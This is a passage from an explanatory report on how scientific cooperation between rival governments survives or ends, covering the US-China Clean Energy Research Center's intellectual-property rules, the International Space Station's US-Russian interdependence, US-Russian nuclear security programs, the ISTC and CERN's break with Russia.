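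Inventors had to report inventions promptly to the other side, which could ask them to delay publication for up to six months while it protected its rights. Partners were supposed to settle disputes by talking, and could then go to arbitration under United Nations rules. Lewis considered such a clause rare in joint research, but the annex allows arbitration only if both sides agree.

The protocol also set terms for a political break. Either government could leave with 90 days' notice, but projects both governments had already approved would continue, with funding, until their planned end. Rights to inventions would outlast the protocol. These clauses offered more protection than the umbrella agreement's vague promises of "best efforts", although the funding still depended on each government making the money available.

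National law also limited what the plans could guarantee. The U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center's *Researchers' Guide to Intellectual Property and Technology Transfer* (2016) explains that the US government keeps a free license to use inventions it has funded. Chinese law lets the state direct other organizations to use certain patents of great national importance, in return for royalties.

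### An imagined invention

Suppose a small American company holds US and Chinese patents on a sensor that detects overheating in car batteries. It joins a project with a Chinese university that has years of data on battery fires. Before the work starts, the company declares the sensor in writing as background. It does not have to license the sensor to anyone, but it agrees to lend the university ten sensors for research.

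In the second year, an engineer from the company and a professor from the university design a circuit that uses the sensor to shut down a battery before it catches fire. Their employers own the circuit jointly. The professor wants to publish at once, but the company asks for a delay of a few months so that both employers can apply for patents. The company can then sell the circuit in the United States, and the university can license it to a Chinese carmaker, each without the other's permission. They have to agree before either sells it in Germany.

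The carmaker finds that the circuit works only with the company's sensor. Since the sensor is background, the company can refuse to license it or charge a high price. The joint patent gives the university a share of the circuit but no rights to the sensor.

The company is in a weaker position if a student at the university, working alone, makes the sensor twice as sensitive. That improvement belongs to the university unless a contract provides otherwise, so the company might have to pay to use it in its own product. The company could have asked for rights to improvements at the start, but according to the center's guide, such a demand may raise problems under Chinese competition law.

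The student may also have worked out how the company makes its sensors. A confidentiality agreement can forbid her to pass this on, but she will still know it. Such know-how is often worth more than a patent, which the owner has to publish, so a cautious company might keep the sensor out of the joint project. AI developers have a great deal of this kind of know-how.

### What the evaluations found

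In practice, most American companies were that cautious. GAO's *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016) reports that American participants shared background intellectual property with Chinese organizations in only 3 of the more than 80 projects in the first five years. The figure comes from a survey the Department of Energy conducted in December 2015.

The auditors also asked 12 participating organizations about intellectual property, though they did not consider the sample representative. Eight had found the Technology Management Plan helpful, while the others had seen no effect or had not had a chance to test it. One American participant used the plan to settle a dispute with a Chinese company that wanted an exclusive license. The settlement let the participant sell to other Chinese companies as well.

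Several of the seven companies in the sample said that sharing with any potential competitor was risky. Three had additional concerns about working in China, such as doubts about the courts. Better Chinese patent law would therefore have removed only part of the companies' reluctance to share.

*Managing intellectual property rights in cross-border clean energy collaboration* (Lewis, 2014), a separate study of the center's early years, reported similar findings. Many participants said the plan had eased their worries, but few had tested whether it worked. The center was producing inventions, but very few came from work involving both Americans and Chinese. In her testimony, Lewis suggested that this was partly because researchers with no legal training would often rather lose a promising project than risk mishandling a patent negotiation.

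The center's first US-China intellectual property agreement for a single project came in February 2017, more than seven years after the launch. CERC-BEE's *CERC BEE Drafts Groundbreaking Joint IP Agreement* (2017) describes the product as free, open-source software for finding energy savings in buildings. Because the partners meant to give the software away, this was about the easiest case for the lawyers to handle.

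The center is hard to judge by its total output. GAO counted 13 invention disclosures, 26 patent applications and 15 new products by the end of 2015. But the center's annual report lists 33 disclosures by 2014 from the vehicles consortium alone, 21 in the United States and 12 in China, so the two must have counted different things. GAO also criticized the center for setting no targets for its main measures, though it did have a target that 100% of its projects be joint. In 2014, the center counted 58 joint projects, while Lewis counted 88 projects in total and described almost all of them as joint.

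The World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organization, surveyed project leaders and core researchers in the coal consortium for *U.S.-China Clean Energy Collaboration*. Nearly 90% of the project leaders said the consortium had strengthened research capacity and helped them find partners and funding. WRI found that participants readily shared published articles, methods and standards, but were inconsistent about sharing sensitive engineering and market information. Because the respondents were benefiting from the program, the 90% figure deserves some caution, while their admission that sharing was patchy is more convincing.

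### Was working side by side a failure?

The center fell short of its own standard. It had promised, in its guide for researchers, a new kind of collaboration in which the two countries would plan and carry out projects together. But much of the time, Americans and Chinese seem to have worked on related problems and compared results, which was closer to the older model the center was supposed to replace.

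But comparing results can be useful. Testing a battery over its full life takes months or years, so the vehicles consortium saved months of work by sharing test data. The coal consortium persuaded two power companies to share operating and cost data. Huaneng, a Chinese company, had reported that it could capture carbon dioxide at a plant near Shanghai for about $30 a metric ton. American researchers modeled the same system at a Duke Energy plant in Indiana and estimated $60 to $68. The gap seemed to come mainly from the cost of capital. Both countries learned about the cost of a technology they might need without either company having to give up a patent.

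Caution probably also helped the center politically. The congressional commission that heard Lewis in 2014 was worried about the risks to American companies' technology. When GAO investigated, participants reported no significant problems with how the government had managed those risks. Such problems are easier to avoid when companies share so little. Critics would have had a much stronger case against the center if it had moved valuable designs to China in its first five years.

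The disadvantage of working side by side is that each partner can carry on alone. If the center had closed in 2016, American companies would have lost useful data and access to Chinese demonstration sites, but few would have had to abandon a product. Working side by side was a reasonable way to get through the first years, but it gave neither government a strong reason to fight for a third term.

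### How the center ended

The end of the funding is easier to date than the end of the agreement. The two presidents renewed the center in November 2014, and the second phase was due to run from 2016 to 2020. Work on buildings continued into 2021, but the governments did not start a third phase. An overview by CERC-BEE (2021) puts the Department of Energy's contribution at $2.5 million a year, matched by China, and counts more than 230 researchers in 75 organizations. It lists benefits to American taxpayers, industry and foreign policy, and reads like a case for more funding.

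The protocol had a first term of ten years and was then set to renew automatically for five years at a time, as long as the umbrella science agreement was in force. That agreement was in force for the November 2019 renewal, but the next renewal date, in November 2024, fell during a lapse of three and a half months. The two governments later backdated the agreement to cover the gap, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the protocol is still in force.

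The U.S. Department of Energy's own records are inconclusive. Its database entry for the coal consortium, *Agreement on the Technology Management Plan*, still has the status "Active", as does its entry for buildings, but the department lists the plan for trucks as expired. The center may therefore have survived legally, but its funding ended in about 2020 or 2021, and the program's joint research ended with it.

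Patents do not seem to have ended the center, since neither Lewis nor GAO found a serious dispute over them. Most likely, no leader wanted a third phase enough to arrange one. Presidents had personally backed the center in 2009 and 2014, when climate was one of the easier subjects for the two countries to discuss. By 2020 the United States was leaving the Paris climate agreement, and the governments were fighting over tariffs, technology and the pandemic. The Biden administration resumed climate talks with China in 2021 but did not revive the center. The five-year plans had helped the work continue through the trade disputes of 2018 and 2019, but once the plans expired, the program would end unless the governments renewed it.

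### Security rules and the individual scientist

In 2016, one participant warned GAO's auditors that being associated with a government program might become risky if relations between the governments became strained, and within a few years many American scientists had reason to agree.

Governments use research security rules to stop foreign states from secretly acquiring or influencing research. Many of these rules apply to people, whereas export controls apply mainly to technologies. Scientists who seek US federal grants have to disclose their foreign jobs, funding and affiliations. If they leave something out, they can lose the grant or their job, and prosecutors may charge them with fraud. In 2019 the Department of Energy also barred staff at its national laboratories from joining recruitment programs run by China and a few other governments. National laboratories led the American side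 of the buildings consortium and, in the second phase, of the department's vehicles consortium.

Visa rules can keep a Chinese engineer out of an American laboratory even when the joint project has money and an approved plan. In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the United States linked to China's military modernization. By September the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas.

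The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, exposed individual researchers to prosecution. The department set it up to fight economic espionage, but many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to China rather than stolen secrets. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, with hiding such ties from the Department of Energy, which funded his research. They dropped the case a year later, reportedly after Energy Department officials told them the department had not required him to disclose those ties. When the Justice Department ended the initiative, it said it had found no bias in the prosecutions but acknowledged that the program had created a harmful perception of bias.

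The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent during the initiative's last months. About 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. The sample was not random, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. These were often the scientists best able to run a joint project with China, because they knew the language and the laboratories.

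The case for security rules is also strong. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, helped arrange for an engineer at GE Aviation to lecture at a Chinese university, then tried to get details of the company's jet engine fan blades from him. An American jury convicted Xu in 2021. The same year another jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to investigators about his part in a Chinese recruitment program. Nobody accused Lieber of passing on secrets, but a government that pays for research can reasonably expect to know who else is paying the researcher.

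China, the world's largest manufacturer, can also make better use of what it learns than the Soviet Union could. The Corson panel's reassuring 1982 finding about universities may therefore understate the risk today.

Harmless research is also hard to separate from sensitive research. Texas A&M University ran a climate modeling laboratory with the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado and a national laboratory in Qingdao. Mesa reports in *China-US Climate Collaboration Ended Due to Security Concerns* that the university closed the partnership in December 2021, citing potential foreign interference. Climate research can be sensitive because better ocean forecasts can help a navy operate its submarines.

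A program can lose its participants in this way even if neither government cancels it. A professor decides not to apply, a university lawyer advises against a visit, and a graduate student chooses a safer topic. Each choice may be sensible, and none appears in the official record of the agreement. The second phase of the Clean Energy Research Center overlapped with most of the China Initiative, so some of its participants probably faced such choices. The evaluations cover only the earlier years, so they cannot show how many withdrew.

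Disclosure rules are easier to defend than prosecutions over missing paperwork, and a binational program could make them safer to follow. The center advised partners to describe their background intellectual property before a project began. A program could go further and require scientists to declare their foreign positions and funding at the start, and the agency would confirm in writing which ones it accepts. Written confirmation would not bind a later administration, but prosecutors would find it much harder to accuse a scientist of hiding a tie that the agency had approved.

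## Joint projects that neither side can run alone: the space station

The United States and Russia need each other's equipment to keep the International Space Station in orbit. In the US-China Clean Energy Research Center, by contrast, each country could continue its own half of the work after the center lost its funding. The United States and Russia have run the station together since 1998, including after Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

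Mutual dependence holds a project together by making it expensive to leave:

*cost of leaving = value of the joint project − value of what a partner could do alone*

A government loses little by leaving a joint project if the partners work in parallel, but much more if each half is nearly useless by itself. It may still leave if the political gain outweighs the loss, and it has less to lose once it can replace what the other side supplied.

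### From Apollo-Soyuz to a shared station

The first joint flight hardly made either side dependent on the other. In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz for about two days, and the crews visited each other and did a few experiments. Apollo's cabin held nearly pure oxygen at about a third of sea-level pressure, while Soyuz held ordinary air, so NASA built an airlock to connect them. Soviet engineers lowered the pressure in Soyuz to make the crossing quicker. The two teams also designed a docking mechanism that let either ship take the active part.

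Both countries had their own spacecraft before the flight and needed nothing from each other afterwards. The United States let the space agreement lapse in 1982, and no American spacecraft docked with a Soviet or Russian one again until June 1995.

By the early 1990s the American and Russian space programs were both in trouble. The planned American station, Freedom, had run far over budget, and in June 1993 the House of Representatives came within one vote of canceling it. Russia knew more than anyone about keeping people in orbit for months but had little money. Later that year the Clinton administration invited Russia to join a redesigned station, hoping to save money and to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to countries that wanted missiles.

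The Shuttle-Mir program prepared the United States and Russia to run the International Space Station together. Between 1995 and 1998 the American shuttle docked nine times with the Russian station Mir, using a mechanism based on the 1975 Apollo-Soyuz design, and seven Americans lived on board for months at a time. NASA paid Russia about $400 million. In 1997 a fire broke out on Mir, and a cargo ship later hit the station and punctured a module. Some members of Congress wanted to stop sending Americans, but NASA continued. American and Russian flight controllers learned to handle emergencies together before either side depended on the other to keep the new station running.

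### What each country supplies

The station has a Russian segment and an American one, with the European and Japanese laboratories attached to the American side. It orbits at a height of about 400 kilometers, where thin air constantly slows it down. Without an occasional push it would fall to Earth, probably within a year or two. Most of these pushes come from Russian engines, either on the Zvezda service module or on the Progress cargo ships that dock with the station. The Progress ships also deliver the propellant.

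The American segment usually controls which way the station points. Four gyroscopes, with wheels that spin 6,600 times a minute, absorb the twisting forces from air drag and gravity without burning fuel. But they can only absorb so much:

*stored momentum = twisting force × time*

Together the gyroscopes can store about 19,000 newton-meter-seconds of angular momentum, so a steady torque of one newton-meter would bring them to their limit in a little over five hours. Controllers orient the station so that the torques on it mostly cancel out over each orbit. When the gyroscopes reach their limit anyway, Russian thrusters hold the station steady while the gyroscopes shed the stored momentum.

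| What the station needs | Main supplier | Substitute by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes to a higher orbit | Russia | American cargo ships, which have given smaller pushes since 2022 |
| Day-to-day pointing | United States | Russian thrusters, at a high cost in fuel |
| Unloading the gyroscopes | Russia | No full American substitute |
| Electricity | United States | Small Russian solar arrays, enough for part of the Russian segment |
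| Crew transport | Both since 2020 | Each country's ship backs up the other's |

If Russia left, NASA would have power and laboratories but would urgently need another way to push and steer a structure of more than 400 tonnes. Russia would keep its engines but have far too little electricity without the United States. Neither side could easily detach its segment, because the designers never planned for a separation, and cables and pipes connect the modules inside and out. A Russian company built Zarya, the module that joins the two segments, but the United States paid for it and owns it.

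Having two partners also protected the station when one of them had an accident. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, NASA grounded its remaining shuttles for more than two years, while Russia's Soyuz and Progress spacecraft kept the station crewed and supplied.

### The 1998 agreement and payment in kind

Fifteen governments signed the space station's governing agreement in January 1998. Unlike the US-China science agreement, it has no expiry date, so opponents have no renewal to block. A partner can leave with a year's notice, and the others should then try to agree with it on terms that keep the station going.

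Each partner keeps legal control of its own crew members and the modules it registers. An invention made in a module counts as made in the country that registered that module. The partners waive most claims against each other for damage. They have to share the information needed to connect the parts and keep them safe, but they can protect detailed designs. These rules let rivals build the station together without teaching each other how to build all of it.

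The agreement also calls for the partners to keep payments to a minimum, partly through barter. Europe, for example, built two connecting modules for NASA in return for the shuttle launch of its laboratory. (ITER's members also contribute mostly parts.) Barter, like parallel funding, keeps money and jobs at home. It also makes a partner harder to replace, since a government can replace lost money more easily than a service module.

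NASA and Russia have sometimes relied on payments. In 2000 Congress barred most payments to Russia for the station, to discourage Russian arms sales to Iran, and in 2005 it had to make an exception so that NASA could buy seats on Soyuz. After the shuttle retired in 2011, Soyuz was the only way for astronauts to reach the station. The price of a seat rose to about $90 million by 2020. The dependence had become lopsided, because Russia probably needed the money less than NASA needed the seats.

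### Crimea, 2014

NASA was in this weak position when Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. On April 2 the agency told its staff to suspend most contact with the Russian government, including visits, meetings, emails and calls. It exempted station operations and multilateral meetings outside Russia. It had little choice about the station, because two Americans were in orbit and only Russian spacecraft could bring them home.

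Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister under American sanctions, joked that the United States could send its astronauts up by trampoline. In May he said Russia would reject an American proposal to run the station beyond 2020, and he threatened to stop selling rocket engines for American military launches. But Russia kept delivering the engines, and in early 2015 its space agency backed running the station until 2024.

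Cooperation on the station survived the Crimea crisis, but the crisis helped weaken NASA's dependence on Russia for crew flights. NASA was already paying companies to develop crew ships and had blamed the delays on Congress for not providing enough money. After Crimea, the case for the ships was much easier to make. In September 2014, NASA awarded contracts worth up to $2.6 billion to SpaceX and $4.2 billion to Boeing. SpaceX's Crew Dragon first carried astronauts to the station in 2020.

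### Ukraine, 2022

On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, President Biden said new sanctions would damage Russia's aerospace industry, including its space program. Rogozin, who by then headed the Russian space agency Roscosmos, asked publicly who would keep the station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. A Soyuz still brought the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei home on schedule. In April, Rogozin said normal relations on the station would require an end to the sanctions. Russia remained in the station partnership even though the sanctions were not lifted.

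Vladimir Putin removed Rogozin on July 15, 2022, and NASA announced an agreement to exchange crew seats the same day. Less than two weeks later, Rogozin's successor, Yuri Borisov, told Putin that Russia would leave the station "after 2024". NASA said it had received no formal notice, and in 2023 Russia committed to staying until 2028. A government can use a phrase like "after 2024" to sound defiant at home without giving up anything, so formal notice is a much better guide to its intentions than an interview.

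Under the exchange, American astronauts fly on Soyuz and Russian cosmonauts fly on American ships, and neither side pays. In March 2025, for example, a Dragon took up two Americans, a Japanese astronaut and the cosmonaut Kirill Peskov (NASA, 2026). If either country must ground its ship, the station still has crew who can run both segments. In December 2022, the Soyuz that had brought up the American Frank Rubio lost its coolant. Engineers moved his seat liner to a docked Dragon so that he could escape in an emergency, until Russia sent a replacement Soyuz.

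The seats are valuable. NASA's latest award to SpaceX is $946 million for three crew flights (Wall, 2026, *NASA awards SpaceX $946 million for 3 more astronaut missions*), or about $79 million a seat at four seats a flight. NASA agreed to the seat exchange when it no longer needed Soyuz for ordinary crew transport, which suggests that partners can also stay together to keep a backup.

### The station in late 2026

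The station's age now causes almost as much friction as the war. Tiny cracks in a tunnel attached to Zvezda have leaked air since 2019, most recently about a pound a day. Roscosmos planned a more extensive repair for June 5, 2026, according to Billings (2026) in *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station due to air leaks*. NASA told five crew members to wait in a Dragon in case they had to evacuate. NASA soon sent them back to work because the Russians had decided only to take measurements. The confusion may have come from poor communication between the control centers, but the agencies also disagreed about how to repair the cracks, according to the South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026). Because the partners depend on each other, each has a strong interest in how the other maintains its part of the station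 but no authority over that work.

Five weeks later the two agencies agreed to run the station through 2030, two years longer than Russia had previously accepted. The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, had traveled to the launch site in Kazakhstan and also discussed technical standards for future stations. Russian broadcaster Zvezda's *Russia and the US Agree to Continue Joint Work on the ISS Until 2030* reports that nobody signed any documents.

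In October, Roscosmos head Dmitry Bakanov said that the seat exchange would run until 2030 at the Americans' request, as Kashevarova (2026) reported in *Bakanov Points to Continuing Joint Space Projects with the US*. NASA confirmed in November that the exchange would continue, according to *NASA and Roscosmos Extend Agreement on Exchange Flights to the ISS* (2026), from the Russian news site Lenta.ru.

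Retiring the station will also require both countries. *Progress and an American Vehicle Will Jointly Guide the Space Station out of Orbit* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, describes a plan to deorbit it with two Progress ships and a new SpaceX vehicle, which NASA is buying for $843 million. The SpaceX vehicle will carry six times as much fuel as an ordinary Dragon. NASA and Roscosmos still have to sign an agreement on who is responsible for what.

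The planned date for bringing the station down keeps changing. In August, Roscosmos expected to start lowering the station's orbit in 2028, a process that would take about two years. By October, Bakanov said the station would come down in 2031 or 2032, and Sputnik reported that Russia was discussing with its partners whether to keep it running until 2032. NASA sees no technical obstacle to operating the station past 2030, according to Govorit Moskva's *NASA Confirms Extension of Agreement with Roscosmos*.

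The US Congress is moving the same way. On December 8, 2026, House and Senate negotiators announced a final agreement on a bill to extend operations through 2032, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *NASA Authorization Act of 2026 Ensures U.S. Will Remain Global Leader* (2026). Both chambers still had to pass it. The main motive is competition with China and has little to do with Russia. *Congress wants the International Space Station to keep flying until 2032* quotes the Senate committee's summary of an earlier version, which warned against "ceding leadership to China before commercial stations are ready".

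### The Wolf Amendment and China's station

The United States took the opposite approach with China. In 2011 Frank Wolf, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, added a clause to a spending law barring the agency from working bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies. Congress has renewed the clause, known as the Wolf Amendment, in some form ever since. NASA can still join multilateral projects that include China, and it can seek exceptions by certifying to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that the work carries no risk of leaking sensitive technology. It used this process to let NASA-funded scientists apply to study moon rocks that a Chinese probe brought back in 2020.

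The original clause also covered the White House science office, whose head co-chairs the US-China science commission. The office still spent about $3,500 hosting Chinese officials in May 2011. GAO found that this broke the law, but the Justice Department disagreed.

Wolf argued that China's military ran its space program and would use any cooperation to acquire American technology. Supporters can point out that China finished its station, Tiangong, only in 2022, more than two decades after the first crew moved into the international one. Tiangong is also much smaller, at about 100 tonnes with a usual crew of three. Building a station together would have passed know-how to Chinese engineers.

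Critics of the amendment reply that exclusion pushed China to build everything itself, including docking systems and life support, and gave Chinese leaders a good reason to pay for it. Chinese officials said in 2007 they would like to join the international station. China can now offer other countries access to its own station, and in 2025 it agreed to train Pakistani astronauts to fly there. American engineers see little of how the Chinese program works.

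The timing counts against the strongest version of either view. In 1992, nineteen years before the amendment, China approved a crewed program that was to end in a space station. It launched its first small orbital laboratory in September 2011, only five months after the amendment became law, so engineers must have designed it well before. Exclusion was also incomplete, because China bought Russian help in the 1990s, and its Shenzhou crew ship closely resembles Soyuz. The amendment probably sped up or slowed China's program only a little. The earlier decision not to invite China onto the International Space Station may have mattered more, but there is no way to test that.

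Excluding China left the United States with much less influence. In 2022 Russia risked losing the station if it broke with NASA. China has nothing comparable at stake with the United States in space, so neither government would have a reason to protect joint spaceflight in a crisis over Taiwan.

### Where dependence fails

Rogozin's remarks in 2022 show that a partner can also use dependence as a threat. The threat was weak because Russia would have lost the station too, and its own cosmonauts were on board. The same threat would have been more dangerous in 2014, when NASA depended on Soyuz for every crew flight. A program is safer if a break would hurt both partners about equally soon, because a partner that can hold out for a year has a large advantage over one that can hold out for a week.

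Europe depended on Russia for the rocket and landing platform of its Rosalind Franklin Mars rover, which was due to launch in September 2022. The European Space Agency still suspended the partnership three weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, though this meant years of delay and the cost of a new lander. Europe could wait because the rover was still on the ground and nobody's life depended on it, whereas the space station had people on board and could not be put into storage. CERN was also able to keep its accelerators running when it ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024.

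The United States and Russia are becoming less dependent on each other for a space station as both prepare replacements. Russia still plans to start launching modules for its own station in 2028. In October 2026 NASA asked American companies for proposals to build commercial stations, according to Houston Public Media's *NASA is decommissioning the ISS* (2026). Aviation Week's *Concerns Loom Amid Space Station Successor Program Delay* reports that the bidders are worried about the schedule and the budget. Delays probably prolong the cooperation, since neither country wants to be left without a station, but once both have replacements they will need another reason to fly together.

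A research program can rarely create dependence this strong. If a government stops a grant program, some scientists lose money and a project ends early, but no station falls out of orbit. Software and test results create even less dependence, because a partner that has a copy can keep using it after cooperation ends. A joint project in AI safety would create lasting dependence only if each side kept supplying something the other could not copy, such as access to its own computers or new data every year. Rivals would be reluctant to rely on each other for anything that important.

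## Why some programs ended, and what separates them from the survivors

The United States and Russia kept the space station running after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In the same year they stopped almost all their joint work on nuclear security, which had lasted more than twenty years and arguably did more for the safety of both countries than the station did. Russia was also leaving a center that paid former weapons scientists. A decade later CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutes, the only one of these three breaks clearly caused mainly by war.

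### The nuclear laboratories

The laboratories that design American and Russian nuclear weapons began working together after the joint test measurements of 1988. In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union dissolved, their directors exchanged visits. That November, scientists from both sides met at Los Alamos in New Mexico and signed an agreement on joint experiments, which their governments later approved and funded. *Russian-American Collaborations* (Younger, 1993) reports that getting past the bureaucratic obstacles and political hesitation had taken a year.

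Many of the experiments used pulsed power, which releases stored energy in a very short burst to create intense currents and magnetic fields. Los Alamos and its counterpart in the closed city of Sarov ran the first one together in September 1993. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Science Collaboration* counts more than 25 joint campaigns and over 400 papers. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, had concluded that the Russians knew as much about nuclear weapons as the Americans did. Each side had to guard its secrets, but he saw little danger in sharing science.

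The US government mainly wanted to prevent theft. Russia had inherited hundreds of tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and 25 kilograms is enough for a bomb. In the 1990s, some guards left their posts to look for food in the woods. From 1995, the American laboratories helped install fences, cameras and tracking equipment at dozens of Russian sites. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) puts the Energy Department's spending on this work in Russia at more than $1 billion over two decades. In an earlier audit, GAO counted over $2.2 billion through 2006, but that total included Defense Department spending and work in other countries.

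Hecker, the former director, points out in *Epilogue* (2023), the closing chapter of a history of the partnership, that nobody stole a Russian nuclear weapon and that little material went missing. That is an impressive record, though nobody can say how many thefts there would have been without the program. GAO's auditors reported a narrower but firmer measure, American teams' ratings of how well 25 sites could maintain their own security systems. Between GAO's 2010 review and the last ratings, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ratings fell by about half.

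### Liability, access and the end of the umbrella

A 1992 umbrella agreement governed American threat-reduction aid to Russia, including the security work. It protected the US government and its contractors from almost all liability for accidents in Russia, even those caused by Americans. Contractors wanted this protection because a nuclear accident could ruin them, but it left Russia to pay for damage that others caused.

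The dispute over liability first ended a smaller program, the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which began in 1998 and created jobs for weapons workers in Russia's closed cities. In 2003 Russia rejected an American demand for blanket protection from liability, and the governments agreed only on three more years to finish existing projects. Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Program Expires* credits the initiative with about 1,600 jobs and with helping to turn a warhead factory in Sarov into a computer center. By the time the initiative expired in September 2006, the governments had compromised on liability, but officials in both countries thought Russia's economic recovery had made the aid less necessary.

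Access was also unequal. Americans inspected the Russian sites they were paying to improve, but Russians had no comparable right to see American sites, because Russia was not funding work there. Russian specialists did visit some American facilities to study modern security systems. Russia also kept the Americans out of major facilities in three closed cities.

In 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the umbrella agreement. Digges (2013), writing for the environmental group Bellona, reported complaints from Moscow that the program exposed too many military secrets and made Russia look like a charity case. The Arms Control Association's *Russian-U.S. Cooperative Threat Reduction Beyond Nunn-Lugar and Ukraine* reports that Russian nationalists similarly resented the donor-recipient model.

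The agreement expired on June 17, 2013, and a narrower arrangement replaced it. Russia would pay to destroy its own missiles and chemical weapons, but the work on nuclear material could continue. Russia could also bring a legal claim over an accident if 90 days of talks failed. Horner and Collina, in *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back*, quote a State Department official who called the result "more of an equal partnership". Paul Walker, a former congressional staffer, thought Russia had decided that the money was not worth having foreigners at its most sensitive military sites.

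In September 2013 the governments also signed an agreement on nuclear and energy research, which could have given the laboratories a more equal basis for their work. They hardly used it. After the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014, both governments refused to let their weapons scientists meet. Hecker describes a stalemate in which the United States still wanted to work on security but withheld approval for science and nuclear energy, while Russia wanted the science and energy work but not the security work. Each thought it was doing the other a favor by agreeing to the work the other wanted.

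On December 16, 2014, Russia formally refused further American help in protecting its largest stocks of nuclear material, according to a Boston Globe report carried in Carnegie Endowment's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Alliance* (2015). Congress then made that help hard to resume. Since fiscal year 2015, it has largely barred the Energy Department's nuclear security agency from funding new work in Russia. The energy secretary may waive the ban, but none had done so when GAO reported in 2020. By then, a waiver required an urgent nuclear threat in Russia and the consent of two other cabinet secretaries. Few Americans have visited the sites since 2014, so the United States no longer knows how well the equipment it paid for is working.

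By October 2016, almost all of the partnership's joint work had ended, but the 2013 research agreement was still in place. Russia suspended the agreement that month instead of ending it. *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States and ends reactor conversion* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2016) quotes the official explanation that this would preserve the legal framework in case relations improved.

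### The center for former weapons scientists

The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) gave weapons scientists civilian work so that they would not sell their skills to countries that wanted nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. US Secretary of State James Baker and Russian President Boris Yeltsin announced it in February 1992. The United States, Russia, Japan and the European Union signed its founding agreement that November, and it opened in Moscow in 1994. The agreement applied only provisionally while it awaited a vote in the Russian parliament, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. It was still provisional in 2010, when Russia decided to leave.

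The center's projects included vaccine research, fusion and the tracking of space debris. Arms Control Wonk (2010) puts its total funding at $836 million, from Western governments, Japan, South Korea and some businesses. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* reports that the center had supported about 76,000 scientists, most of them Russian.

In December 2009 ISTC's board celebrated the center's fifteenth anniversary, and the funding countries renewed their support, according to ISTC (2009). Eight months later President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal without giving a reason. The order left the future of more than 340 Russian projects uncertain until June 2011, when Russia agreed to let those with approved funding finish. The Moscow office closed in July 2015, and the secretariat moved to Kazakhstan, as ISTC's *Withdrawal of the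 Russian Federation from the Agreement* records. The center survived because it had other members, though Russia had been the main reason for creating it.

Sergei Kislyak, who had negotiated the center's creation and was by then Russia's ambassador in Washington, gave the fullest explanation. "The mission has been accomplished," he told a reporter in 2011, adding that the center was a little outdated. He had a point, since most Soviet-era weapons scientists had retired or died. The Moscow Times also reported that the security services of both countries had long worried that secrets would leak through joint work.

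The center had American critics too. Congressional investigators found that Russian weapons institutes were using American money to recruit younger scientists, which helped keep those institutes running. In 2008 Congress objected that some of the institutes receiving US aid were also working on an Iranian nuclear power plant. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, thought that supporting these institutes had probably undone whatever good the center did. His criticism is fair for the later years, but he understates the danger in the early 1990s, when thousands of bomb designers would likely have gone unpaid without the center.

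### How aid became unacceptable

Both of these programs began when Russia was too poor to refuse. The center's $836 million comes to about $52 million a year, spread across several countries. Unpaid scientists depended on that money in 1994, but by 2011 Russia held almost $500 billion in currency reserves, nearly ten thousand times the center's yearly spending. The money had become trivial to the Russian government, while giving foreigners access to its institutes still had drawbacks.

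The timing suggests that this recovery mattered more than political strain. Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008 led to the suspension of many US-Russian security programs, but the two countries' work against the spread of weapons continued mostly uninterrupted. Two years later, when relations were improving and the governments had just signed a nuclear arms treaty, Russia decided to leave the center. It also turned down the umbrella agreement well over a year before it annexed Crimea.

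The annexation still ended what remained of the cooperation. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, told PRI (2015) that it was "no longer politically sustainable" in Russia to accept help as if the country were weak. The Belfer Center's *Russia puts positive spin on nuclear security cooperation* reports that Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, blamed the American sanctions and said it would return to cooperation on the basis of "equality, mutual benefit, and respect". That may have been mostly public relations, but Bunn also called for "a partnership among equals, not a donor-recipient relationship" in a statement for the Belfer Center.

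Equal treatment can be expensive for the weaker partner. American specialists told GAO auditors that Russia would insist on it in any future program, but that Russian nuclear sites often could not pay for their staff to travel. Israel and Japan each paid their own share while they were the weaker partner. This made later governments less likely to see the programs as charity, and it gave the two countries less reason to leave once they were richer.

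### CERN's break with Russia

CERN's cooperation with Moscow had no such problem. The laboratory first formalized it in 1967 and continued it through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the Russian annexation of Crimea. Soviet and Russian physicists contributed their own skills and equipment. For one detector, Russia melted down more than a million brass shell casings from an old navy stockpile and machined the metal into parts.

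About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Two weeks after the invasion began, CERN's council, which represents the member governments, suspended Russia's observer status. CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia renewed automatically every five years unless either party gave at least six months' notice. In December 2023, the council decided to let it expire on November 30, 2024 (CERN, 2023). The ban applied to institutes, so Russяns who found a job at an institute elsewhere could stay.

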